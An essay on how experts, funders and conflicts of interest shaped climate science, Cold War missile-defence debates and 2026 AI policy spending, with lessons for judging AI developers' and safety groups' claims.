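Governments would probably spend less on climate research if nobody worried about the climate, so scientists have an incentive to sound the alarm. If this had distorted their work, they should have predicted more warming than an oil company's scientists did. But the 18 academic and government projections that Supran and colleagues used for comparison averaged 0.19°C of warming per decade, slightly less than the 0.20°C average of Exxon's own projections. The two sets aren't fully independent, because Exxon's scientists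 often worked with academics, but Exxon had good reason to look for a lower number.

A more dramatic test began in November 2009, when someone published more than a thousand private emails from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit, which maintains one of the main records of global temperature. Critics said the emails showed scientists manipulating data and keeping rivals out of journals. Investigators included a British parliamentary committee, Pennsylvania State University (which employed one of the scientists) and two panels that East Anglia appointed.

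The most thorough inquiry, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, concluded in July 2010 that the scientists' "rigour and honesty" were not in doubt. To test the claim that they had hidden or doctored temperature data, Russell's team downloaded the raw figures from public sources and wrote its own program to process them. The work took less than two days and produced much the same warming trend as the scientists' own.

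But the inquiry also found that the scientists had repeatedly resisted requests for information, and that the unit's director had asked colleagues to delete emails about an IPCC report. It also judged that a graph on the cover of a 1999 UN report was misleading. The graph's makers knew that one set of tree rings had stopped tracking temperature after about 1960, so they replaced the later part with thermometer readings and didn't say so on the graph. They had discussed the problem openly in scientific papers, but a reader of that report couldn't have known. The experts had told the public less than they knew, though the gap was much smaller than Exxon's.

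It is fair to criticise the choice of investigators. East Anglia chose and paid for two of the panels that examined its own staff, and Lord Oxburgh, who chaired one of them, also chaired a wind energy company. The most convincing answer came from an outsider, the physicist Richard Muller, who distrusted the existing temperature records. He built a new one at Berkeley, partly funded by a foundation run by the oil billionaire Charles Koch. By 2012 he had found essentially the same warming and announced that humans were almost entirely to blame.

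### The 2010 review and the conflict-of-interest policy

The glacier error and the emails led the UN and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, to ask for a review of the IPCC. The InterAcademy Council, a body formed by the world's science academies, appointed twelve experts under the economist Harold Shapiro. The council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) called for stronger management, more openness about how the IPCC picks its authors, and more consistent language about uncertainty. The panel found that, in the 2007 report, some authors had expressed high confidence in statements that were vague or had little evidence behind them.

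The review covered only procedures, so it isn't evidence that the climate science is sound. It also received funding from the UN Environment Programme, one of the IPCC's two parent agencies. Still, it criticised its client in some detail, and the IPCC (2012) announced that it had finished acting on the recommendations within two years.

One embarrassing finding was that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy. Its chair, Pachauri, had been advising banks and energy companies. The *Daily Telegraph* accused him of profiteering, then withdrew the allegations and apologised, according to Global Warming Is Real's *Recommendations are for managerial reform, not on climate science and assessment reports*. Pielke (2010), in *NAS on COI*, made the more careful argument that the rules of the US National Academy of Sciences would obviously have treated his advisory roles as a conflict. Pielke could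 be right even though Pachauri wasn't corrupt, because a conflict of interest is a tie that could bias someone, whether or not it does.

The current version of the IPCC's 2011 conflict-of-interest policy (IPCC, 2024) distinguishes a conflict of interest from a strong opinion, as the Montreal Protocol's technology panel does. An author who could gain directly from a report's conclusions has a conflict, and must give up the interest, step aside from the relevant decisions or leave. In exceptional cases an author with unique knowledge may stay, but the IPCC must then publish the conflict and its reasons for keeping the author. The IPCC deals with strong opinions by choosing teams whose members disagree.

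The distinction is sensible, and it would clear most people who campaign on AI out of conviction. But it could be too generous, since experts have reputations to protect even when they have no money at stake. Disclosures under the policy do include unpaid roles, such as seats on the boards of advocacy groups.

The enforcement looks weaker than the rules. The disclosure forms are confidential, and the IPCC destroys them five years after the assessment ends. The IPCC (2018) records that in 2013 a committee reviewed the forms of all 45 members of its two bureaus and found no conflicts, although some committee members had worried earlier that the forms contained too little information. Outsiders can't check that finding. The policy also doesn't apply to the government delegates who approve the summaries, some of whom represent countries that depend on oil exports.

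### Private knowledge and public statements

Both sides in the climate dispute had money, strong views and friends in government. They differed in how well their private beliefs matched their public ones. The scientists who wrote the East Anglia emails never expected outsiders to read them, yet 13 years of messages contain no sign that they secretly doubted global warming. In one of the most quoted emails, Kevin Trenberth called it a "travesty" that scientists couldn't explain a recent lack of warming, a complaint he had already made in a published paper.

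For an AI developer, the equivalent evidence would be internal test results and risk estimates, compared with what the company told officials at about the same time. If a developer's testers found that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and a month later its lobbyists assured a ministry that there was no evidence of any such ability, the discrepancy would be as damning as anything in Exxon's files. Conversely, a developer might warn the public about catastrophe while its own staff think the risk is negligible, perhaps to impress investors or to win rules that would hurt smaller rivals.

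A company's spending can also be evidence of what it believes about a risk. In 2015 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that engineers on a gas project off Nova Scotia, in which Mobil was a partner, had allowed for rising seas in their designs during the 1990s. An investigator could ask what an AI developer spends on guarding its models, or which dangers it describes to its insurers.

A safety organisation should face the same check. It is misleading people if its researchers privately put the chance of human extinction at 1% while it tells donors that extinction is likely, or if it publishes alarming experiments and shelves reassuring ones. Outsiders can already check some of this, because many safety researchers argue about their estimates on public web forums under their own names. Developers keep most of the comparable material confidential.

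One worried memo wouldn't be enough evidence, since people in any large organisation disagree. The evidence against Exxon is strong because its scientists briefed senior managers directly, and no company scientist concludes in any of the known documents that human-caused warming wouldn't happen. Estimates of AI risk are also less certain than temperature forecasts, and are often little more than opinions. This matters less than it seems, because the test is whether people report their beliefs honestly. An executive who privately believes the risk is 10% and tells a parliament it is 1% has deceived the parliament, even if the true risk turns out to be zero. A group that is sincerely wrong can also pass the test.

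The biggest difficulty is getting internal documents in time. An Exxon scientist briefed the company's management committee on global warming in 1977, and the public learned of it in 2015. To find out sooner what AI developers believe, governments could require developers to keep their test results and show them to a regulator. They could also protect employees who report a mismatch between those results and the company's public statements. Safety organisations could deposit dated forecasts with someone outside the field, which would take little time or money.

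## Arms control: rival experts paid by states and foundations

AI policy has more in common with the 1960s dispute over nuclear weapons than with the disputes over ozone and climate. Anyone can check an old climate forecast against public temperature records, but the experts who advised governments on nuclear weapons were predicting a kind of war that nobody had fought, and many details of the weapons were secret. Governments paid for much of the advice, and equally qualified experts gave them opposite answers.

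### From American strategists to the 1972 treaty

Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) credits an American epistemic community with the idea of nuclear arms control. Its members were physicists, economists and strategists, many of them at Harvard, MIT or RAND, a research institute that the Air Force funded. They wanted enemies to stay armed but cooperate to make war less likely, less destructive if it came, and cheaper to prepare for, whereas earlier campaigners had mostly wanted disarmament.

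Their main causal belief was that neither side gains by striking first if each could still destroy the other after a surprise attack. If one side builds a missile defence, the other fears losing its ability to retaliate and builds more missiles. The arms controllers therefore wanted both countries to limit their missile defences.

Until about 1967 the Soviet government rejected this, on the grounds that a defensive weapon threatened nobody. American scientists argued the point with Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, and at smaller private meetings. By the spring of 1968 negotiations looked possible. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who organised some of the private meetings, wrote in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (1972) that he believed they had greatly helped to change Soviet opinion. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic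 Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two defensive sites.

Doty was judging the effect of his own work, and Soviet leaders had other reasons to negotiate. The United States had just decided to build a missile defence, and an arms race would have been expensive. Adler's theory allows for such reasons. In Adler and Haas's *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (1992), political institutions select among the new ideas that experts produce and carry abroad. Adler also admits that the arms controllers were several factions united mainly by their opposition to the same rivals.

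### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which covers events into the 1990s, draws on Russian archives and interviews to argue that international networks of scientists and doctors influenced Soviet arms control policy. Many observers instead think these networks had a negligible effect and give the Reagan administration sole credit for ending the Cold War.

In August 1985, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev suspended nuclear tests, and American officials suggested that the Soviets were cheating. In *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), the American physicist Frank von Hippel recalls that his Soviet colleague Evgeny Velikhov proposed inviting a credible third party to check. Velikhov and Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council led the resulting project. In the summer of 1986, American seismologists set up instruments near the main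 Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. According to Hughes's interview with Cochran, *Prequel to Megatons to Megawatts*, the project aimed to show that seismic monitoring could verify a ban on all but very small tests.

The scientists clearly made it easier for a secretive government to admit foreign inspectors. It is less clear whether they changed Gorbachev's mind about testing, since he had already stopped and needed an answer to the accusation of cheating. They didn't persuade the United States to stop, and it went on testing until 1992. Much of the first-hand evidence comes from people who took part, including von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*. They say they hope to inspire other scientists, which is a good reason to check their account against the archives.

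Evangelista attributes the rise and fall of such influence to changes in the Soviet political system. Under the centralised system, foreigners had trouble reaching anyone important, but a leader who liked their idea could impose it. As Soviet politics opened up, outsiders could reach officials more easily but had more trouble getting their ideas adopted.

### Who paid the rival experts

Each camp could accuse the other of serving its funders. The Air Force funded RAND, and the government funded the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, where Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, was a senior figure. The Twentieth Century Fund, a foundation, published one of the founding books on arms control, and the Ford Foundation later supported Doty's research centre at Harvard.

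Funding is a poor guide to what these experts believed. Teller wanted missile defences, but Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory, became a prominent opponent. Albert Wohlstetter's research at RAND on protecting American forces from surprise attack was important to the arms controllers' thinking, yet in 1969 he was the best-known defender of missile defence outside the government. Donald Brennan edited another founding book on arms control and then also publicly supported missile defence. He may have been wrong, but he knew the arms controllers' theory as well as they did. In March 1972, two months before the treaty, Boylan, Brennan and Kahn published *Alternatives to Assured Destruction* under a contract with the Pentagon's research office.

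Secrecy made it harder to tell who was right. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, reassess the agency's secret evidence about Soviet strategy. Officials chose people who already took a darker view of Soviet aims than the agency did, and the panel concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to win a nuclear war. When the panel found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. It also exaggerated several Soviet programmes. Von Hippel and his colleagues note that the Reagan administration took office in 1981 convinced that the Soviets wanted to be able to win a nuclear war.

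### The Senate fight over Safeguard

The scientists who advised American presidents opposed missile defence for most of the 1960s. In January 1967 President Johnson asked all past and present White House science advisers and Pentagon research directors whether the country should build a defence against a Soviet attack. Doty reports that none said yes. That September, Richard Nixon threatened to make missile defence an issue in the next presidential election. Four days later Johnson's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced a "light" system against China.

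In his speech, McNamara cited the scientists' opposition to a heavy missile defence system. Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* (1974) points out that he didn't mention that all but one of them opposed the light system too. Primack and von Hippel side with the critics, but they quote the official hearings at length, so readers can check their account.

The Army then began acquiring land for missiles near Boston and Chicago, and residents objected. In March 1969 President Nixon moved the sites away from cities and renamed the system Safeguard. It used essentially the same equipment, but its main purpose was now to protect the Minuteman missiles that would retaliate after a Soviet attack.

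Senators asked which independent experts had taken part in the review behind this decision. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, said he had talked to the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky. Two days later Panofsky testified that they had met by chance at an airport and talked for about half an hour. He then explained at length why he thought the decision was unwise. The Pentagon also listed members of the President's Science Advisory Committee among the experts it had consulted, but it did not consult the committee until three days after Nixon announced the decision.

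Teller and the Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner both testified in favour of Safeguard, though neither tried to rebut the technical objections. They hoped it would lead to a defence of the whole population, a goal that Nixon had specifically rejected. In August 1969 Safeguard survived the crucial Senate vote by 51 to 50.

A year later John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told senators that a panel of scientists had found that the equipment would "do the job". Two of the panel's members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to the Senate to deny it. The Pentagon then released the report, which said that engineers could devise a more cost-effective defence of Minuteman. The panel reached this unwelcome conclusion even though its chairman was tied to the builders through the institute he ran, which worked on missile defence.

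### The Operations Research Society's inquiry

The two sides could both have been right because, as Doty observed, they had mostly answered different questions. Supporters tried to show that Minuteman would soon be vulnerable. Opponents concentrated on whether Safeguard could protect it, and argued that an attacker could easily destroy the few large radars Safeguard depended on.

The argument about vulnerability depended on a forecast of what share of the Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet first strike in the mid-1970s. Wohlstetter calculated about 5%, while George Rathjens, a former government weapons analyst, estimated about 25%. They disagreed about several assumptions, including whether the Soviets could "reprogram" their missiles, replacing any that failed with others during the attack.

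A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much that could matter. Suppose the Soviets aim 1,500 warheads at 1,000 silos, so that half the silos get two warheads and half get one. Each warhead has an 80% chance of arriving, and one that arrives has a 95% chance of destroying its silo. A single warhead therefore has a 76% chance of destroying its silo, and about 149 silos survive. If Soviet computers let them replace every warhead that fails to arrive, 1,200 working warheads arrive, every silo gets at least one, and only about 40 silos survive, almost three-quarters fewer.

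In November 1969 Wohlstetter, a member of the Operations Research Society of America (ORSA), asked the society to examine his opponents' professional conduct. Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions. ORSA appointed a committee of six, which published its findings in September 1971. The main report was about ten pages of guidelines for analysts, which even Doty thought sound. A 63-page appendix covered the missile debate.

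The committee praised Wohlstetter's calculations and criticised Rathjens for errors and biased assumptions. It also faulted five other people, including Panofsky. Near the end, it conceded that the administration seemed to have avoided the basic issue of how easily an enemy could counter Safeguard. It added that neither side had properly asked whether the country's submarines and bombers could retaliate well enough without it. The physicist Richard Garwin, one of the correspondents in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), complained that these fundamental questions got less than two pages.

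Doty and Garwin thought the committee had checked the wrong calculations. Safeguard was useful only if the Soviets built enough large missiles that too few Minutemen would survive without it, but not enough to overwhelm it. Garwin argued that if this range was as narrow as 10%, the Soviets would have trouble building a force that fell inside it even if they wanted to. Doty added that they could wait until they had more missiles.

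The committee also seems to have used a double standard. It agreed that nobody had shown the Soviets could reprogram missiles in this way, but it let Wohlstetter assume they might and spent nine pages on how they could do it. Panofsky had dismissed a different tactic, exploding submarine-launched warheads above the silos to stop Minuteman from taking off. In that case, the committee wanted doubters to consider every reasonable version and prove that none would work.

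The analyst Howard Margolis, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), thought Rathjens had at first exaggerated how safe Minuteman was. But Margolis pointed out that Rathjens had publicly backed away from that claim two months before the Senate vote, and that a chart he had supposedly misread made no difference to his estimate.

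### Why critics thought a professional society shouldn't judge

ORSA's council voted 8–5 to release the report, and two of the eight had helped draft it. The minority objected to the society acting as a kind of court. ORSA had no agreed rules and no power to summon witnesses, and the people it judged weren't members. The opponents whom ORSA approached had refused to take part, and Panofsky learned of the investigation only when he received the report. Doty added that most of the disputed points, such as whether someone had misread a graph, required no expertise in operations research. He feared scientists would become less willing to advise Congress.

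ORSA's vice-president, Leslie Edie, replied that statisticians may criticise a researcher's statistics whether or not the researcher claims to be a statistician. He was right, and even Garwin said he would not have objected to an article by individuals. But newspapers would treat ORSA's ruling on named people's conduct as the verdict of a whole profession. Philip Morse, the society's first president, threatened to leave because he feared it had become "a pressure group rather than a scientific society".

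The inquiry didn't settle the argument. Among the people Doty knew who understood the subject, all but one of the supporters of missile defence liked the report, and all the opponents disliked it. The Federation of American Scientists was hardly neutral either, because Goldberger chaired it. But its newsletter printed a letter from Donald Rumsfeld, then an adviser to Nixon, congratulating ORSA's president on a "magnificent service". Rumsfeld expected experts who appeared before Congress to be more careful in future.

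Doty proposed instead that congressional committees hire small, balanced panels of consultants who would question the witnesses and stay out of the public debate. Such a panel could have asked Wohlstetter about Safeguard's radars and Rathjens about his assumptions early enough for the answers to affect a vote.

### Did experts persuade leaders, or did leaders pick experts?

If leaders choose the experts who suit them, those experts will look influential without having changed anything. The history of missile defence gives some support to this explanation. Most of the White House's scientific advisers opposed deployment throughout, but presidents made very different decisions.

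| President | Main purpose of the proposed defence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower | Stop a Soviet attack | Didn't deploy |
| Kennedy | Stop a Soviet attack | Didn't deploy, after criticising Eisenhower for the same choice |
| Johnson, 1967 | Stop a small Chinese attack | Deploy Sentinel |
| Nixon, 1969 | Protect Minuteman missiles | Deploy Safeguard |
| Nixon, 1972 | Gain leverage in talks with Moscow | Limit defences by treaty |

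The advice stayed much the same while the decisions kept changing, so the advice alone can't explain them. The best evidence of persuasion is Kennedy's reversal, which Primack and von Hippel credit to his science advisers. He had attacked Eisenhower over missile defence during the campaign, so it would have been easier for him to build a system. But his campaign speeches may not reflect his beliefs, and the argument would be stronger with private notes showing that he wanted the system before his advisers talked to him.

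Johnson and Nixon look more like cases of selection. Each overruled most of his scientific advisers while his officials used scientists' names to defend the decision. Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973. Yet he had also signed a treaty that gave the arms controllers much of what they wanted. They may have changed his options without changing his mind, by turning Congress against a large system and helping to make a treaty acceptable in Moscow.

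Soviet records could help test Doty's claim about the private meetings. If officials first used the American argument about retaliation in their internal papers soon after those meetings, persuasion would be the more likely explanation. If they wrote mainly about the cost of an arms race or the weakness of Soviet radar, the scientists may only have given Moscow a respectable reason for a decision it would have made anyway.

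Experts and officials can also pick theories to suit their policies. Safeguard's supporters kept much the same equipment while its purpose changed, which counts against them on the test of whether a demand continues after the original reasons for it are gone. Their opponents' arguments shifted too. Aaron Wildavsky (1969), in *The Politics of ABM*, noted that people who had once doubted the doctrine of nuclear deterrence were now defending it against missile defence, while many of its old believers had begun to attack it. Some may have learned from new evidence, but it is very unlikely that evidence led both camps to swap theories just when a swap suited their policies.

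### Applying this to AI

Safety advocates cite the arms controllers as a model. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum recommends Adler's article as proof that communities of experts can greatly influence powerful institutions, and likens the arms controllers to effective altruists. Planning to be influential isn't capture, but Team B is a caution for anyone who copies Adler's experts, because its members influenced policy with a worse account of the facts.

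Governments that treat AI as a military asset will keep some evidence secret, and developers will withhold more as trade secrets. Officials may then ask the public to trust unnamed experts, or named ones who can't reply. Packard's use of Panofsky suggests checking with experts before believing that they support a policy. Secrecy needn't prevent all debate. Primack and von Hippel thought that Americans had argued about what Safeguard could do without revealing classified details. Robert Machol, ORSA's president when it published the inquiry, largely agreed in *The ORSA Guidelines Report* (1982), where he called the public airing of the technical arguments salutary.

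AI regulators will still depend on people who build the systems. The *Report of the Task Force on Ballistic Missile Defense* (1966), by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, lists two special advisers from Bell Telephone Laboratories, which was developing the American missile defence system. But some of the best critics, including York and Garwin, had also worked on weapons. Former employees of frontier developers could play the same role in AI policy if their contracts let them speak.

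States will also consult experts whose views suit them. A government that wants to lead in AI has a reason to favour advisers who call the risks small, and one that has fallen behind may prefer advisers who call for a pause. Joint technical work between rival countries can reduce this problem. The scientists in Kazakhstan could all read the same seismic data, even though they disagreed about many things. Researchers from the United States and China could similarly test whether a method detects large training runs, even if they disagree about whether to limit them.

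A split profession is harder to deal with. In a dispute over an AI licensing law, safety researchers might show that a model is dangerous while the law's opponents show that licensing wouldn't make it safer. A legislature that hears only those two arguments could repeat the Safeguard debate. It should make the researchers explain how the law would reduce the danger and the opponents explain what they would do about it instead.

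## Following the money in AI policy

In the missile debate, who paid an expert was a poor predictor of what the expert believed. Funding is still worth tracing in AI policy because it shows which advisers have ties they should disclose. But the records are scattered and easy to misread, and in 2026 several respected news organisations misinterpreted records of the same $20 million.

### Tracing one donation

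In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards. The group has ties to three super PACs, American committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the gift as election money, as did many other outlets.

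According to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, Anthropic had barred Public First Action from spending its gift on federal elections. The company disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political donations by government contractors. Election filings had already hinted at the restriction, because they showed only one contribution from Public First Action, for $50,000, while the three super PACs had reported spending $3.48 million. Transformer thinks the confusion about the gift probably helped the group, because politicians believed it had a rich company behind its campaigns.

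In July Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million and stated openly that Public First Action may not spend either gift on helping or opposing candidates, whether in federal, state or local elections.

The restriction may matter less than it appears to. A non-profit of this kind can't make election campaigning its primary activity, which people usually take to mean that campaigning must stay below half of its spending. Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, so roughly $60 million came from donors other than Anthropic. If it spent only that $60 million, almost $30 million could go to elections. If it also spent Anthropic's $40 million on other work, almost $50 million of the other donors' money could go to elections. Its tax return should eventually show whether it spent more than $30 million on them.

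Education is also hard to distinguish from campaigning. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking people to phone him about AI safeguards. This doesn't necessarily count as political activity under tax law, because the advertisement didn't tell anyone how to vote.

### What each record misses

No single record would have revealed all of this. The main ones have different gaps.

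| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| US lobbying reports | Each organisation's spending per quarter, with the issues and bills it lobbied on | How much went on each issue; most advertising and grants to think tanks |
| EU Transparency Register | Yearly lobbying costs, in bands | Spending on AI alone; lobbying of national governments |
| UK lobbying register | Clients of hired lobbying firms | Companies' own lobbyists; the sums involved |
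| US election filings | Donors to super PACs, and spending on each race | The people behind a non-profit or shell company that donates |
| Foundation grant databases | Recipient, amount and date | Grants the funder leaves out; money the recipient passes on |
| US non-profits' tax returns | Income, spending and grants made | Most donors' names; anything recent, since returns often appear a year or more late |
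| Filings by listed companies | The largest shareholders, and directors' holdings | Small stakes; many political gifts |
| Fellowship programmes' websites | Sponsors, and often the host offices | What the fellows worked on |

The best way to fill a gap is to check grants in a foundation's database against income in the recipient's accounts. This requires the right legal names. Searching for Coefficient Giving in tax returns from its years as Open Philanthropy will turn up little. Even the old name isn't enough, because Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, legally made many of the grants.

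Sometimes the money can't be traced to its source. Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network in AI policy, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Molly White, who tracks technology companies' election spending, writes in her newsletter Citation Needed that the network has four committees and an affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises a report in The Intercept that the network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future didn't respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

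### What the industry spends

Lobbying reports give the firmest figures. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the Project On Government Oversight, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million lobbying the US federal government in the third quarter of 2026. This was 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the beginning of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

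These figures leave out Google, Meta, Microsoft and the investors. They also combine companies that want different things. Nvidia sells chips, while Anthropic wants tighter limits on exporting them. POGO points out that some of the companies favour more oversight, although the head of one advocacy group told it that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up entries in the EU register in 2025 and found that digital companies were spending €151 million a year on lobbying, up from €113 million in 2023. The total includes lobbying on privacy, competition and other technology industry concerns, so the share spent on AI is unknown.

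More money goes to elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI companies, their leaders and their investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors before the 2026 midterm elections. The Center, which wants stricter limits on election spending, describes the money as an open effort to elect friendly candidates. That description isn't accurate for Anthropic's restricted gifts, if the total includes them.

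Much of the rest went to Leading the Future. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. The total it has raised depends on what is counted. In the spring the network claimed to have raised $125 million but had disclosed $50 million, according to Transformer. In April it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In June Citation Needed's tracker showed $75.1 million for the network's four committees.

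The larger numbers may include promises and money held by the non-profit, so the differences don't prove that anyone lied. But promised money may never be given. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI, so anyone who had already counted that gift would have had to subtract it.

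### What safety advocates and their funders spend

Curi's article also has the best single figure for the other side's spending. AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races by mid-October, according to an analysis shared with Axios. The donors include researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research, a non-profit. Curi also reports that the Guardrails Alliance, a safety group supported by technology workers, has raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and non-profit.

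Jacob Eliosoff, one of the donors, told Curi he started giving because he saw how Leading the Future was raising money and didn't want politicians to be too frightened to speak. Eliosoff runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and takes part in New York's effective altruism community. Leading the Future replied that AI legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety should be building a broad coalition.

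The $80 million total for Public First Action is the group's own claim. The group attributes a late surge of donations to anger at Leading the Future, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Public First Action co-founder Brad Carson said the money shows officials they won't "stand alone" if they support safeguards.

Most of the safety field's money has historically come through grants, and Coefficient Giving has been its most important funder. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it gave Georgetown University $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre that advises on AI policy. It gave the RAND Corporation more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biological threats. In 2025 it invited researchers to apply for about $40 million in grants for technical AI safety. It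 also gave $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, which was still a non-profit at the time and is now one of the largest frontier developers.

These grants are public, which is to Coefficient Giving's credit, but they vary a lot in how close they are to politics. Some fund research that might never reach an official, such as an experiment on whether a model deceives its users, while others fund policy centres set up to brief officials. Counting all of Coefficient Giving's AI grants as lobbying would be as misleading as counting every OpenAI engineer's salary as lobbying.

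### Fellows inside government

Funders can also pay for people who work in government. In the United States, non-profits pay fellows to work in congressional offices and federal agencies for a year or so. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. It later reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund a different group of congressional AI fellows, placed by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Both programmes denied that donors direct their fellows' work.

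The two reports are more informative together, because someone who read only the first would think that only safety advocates used sponsored fellows.

Europe has similar arrangements under other names. British departments take people on secondment from outside employers, who may keep paying them. The European Commission uses seconded national experts, who are still paid by their home employers, mostly governments. The Talos Fellowship trains people for careers in European AI policy, but it has placed many of them at think tanks, and those fellows shouldn't be counted as sponsored officials.

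A fellow's salary is small compared with a lobbying budget, but the fellow may draft the questions a legislator asks or the comments a ministry sends to an international meeting, and this work will not appear in any lobbying register. An investigator should find out who pays the fellow, who chose the host office, and whether the fellow works on rules that affect the sponsor. A fellow who works only on farm subsidies poses no problem for AI policy, whoever pays the salary. If the fellow does work on rules that affect the sponsor, the host office can decide whether the fellow needs to step aside from some of that work.

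### Anthropic's shares

Some funders of AI safety groups also own part of a frontier developer. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as another investor. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and is a major donor to safety research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had promised to donate shares worth billions of dollars.

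Critics can fairly call it a conflict of interest when an Anthropic shareholder funds a group that campaigns for rules Anthropic can easily meet, because the shareholder may profit from the campaign. Shareholders can reply that they plan to give the money away. Moskovitz and Tuna, for example, promised in 2010 to donate most of their fortune. That reduces the personal gain but doesn't remove the financial interest, because a foundation with Anthropic shares can make larger grants if the share price rises. The groups that hope for those grants would benefit too.

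The tie also doesn't show which policies anyone will favor. A safety group whose donors own Anthropic shares might still call for a halt in training that would sharply lower the value of those shares. Inferring motives from shared money is harder than finding out who holds it.

Until recently, outsiders could only guess what such a stake was worth. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. They rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. A hypothetical foundation that held one million shares would have had $83 million at the offer price and about $97 million by the evening. It can now look up the value of its holding every day, and so can critics who know how many shares it has.

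Outsiders often won't know whether a donor owns shares in Anthropic. American law generally requires shareholders to identify themselves once they own more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares. At Anthropic's first-day valuation, 5% of the company was worth about $87 billion, so a donor could hold tens of billions of dollars in shares and stay below the threshold. Directors and senior executives must report their holdings. Institutions that manage more than $100 million in listed shares must publish theirs every quarter, and the first of those reports to cover Anthropic should appear in early 2027. For everyone else, the most practical solution is to ask. Safety funders who want people to trust them could publish the size of their stakes before any law requires it.

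### The ledger

The table separates industry money from safety money and puts Anthropic's gifts in a third group. The rows measure different things over different periods, so adding them up would not give a meaningful total.

| Side | Who paid or raised the money | Amount | Period | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, mixed aims | OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia | About $7.5 million | July–September 2026 | US federal lobbying | POGO |
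| Industry, mixed aims | OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia | About $37 million | January 2024–September 2026 | US federal lobbying | POGO |
| Industry | Digital companies | €151 million | One year, as of 2025 | EU lobbying on all subjects | Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl |
| Industry, including Anthropic | AI companies, leaders and investors | Over $180 million | Before the 2026 midterms | Gifts to political groups | Campaign Legal Center |
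| Industry | Leading the Future's committees | $75.1 million | Election cycle, to June 2026 | Money raised | Citation Needed |
| Safety | Safety groups and donors | $48 million | Election cycle, to October 2026 | Money spent on US races | Curi |
| Safety | Coefficient Giving | $55 million | 2019, for five years | Grant to a policy research centre | Funder's grant record |
| Safety | Coefficient Giving | About $40 million | 2025 | Planned grants for technical research | Funder's call for applications |
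| Both | Anthropic | $40 million | February and July 2026 | Gifts that can't go towards elections | Anthropic |
| Both | Dario Amodei | $1 million | May 2026 | Personal gift to a super PAC | Washington Examiner |

Amodei's gift is much smaller than his company's, but the super PAC can spend it on campaigns for or against candidates, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) explains. His gift therefore matters more as election money, despite its size.

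### How totals go wrong

Anthropic's $40 million can easily be counted twice, as industry money in the Campaign Legal Center's total and as safety money in Public First Action's. Suppose the Center counted all $40 million, and Public First Action had raised $100 million after the second gift. If Anthropic is counted as industry, industry has given $180 million and Public First Action's other donors $60 million, a ratio of three to one. If Anthropic is counted on the safety side, the totals are $140 million and $100 million. Because the same gifts can make industry look dominant or the two sides look fairly even, it is better to show Anthropic separately than to assign it to either side.

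An American company with its own lobbyists includes the fees it pays outside lobbying firms in the total it reports. Those firms report the fees too, so adding the reports together counts the fees twice.

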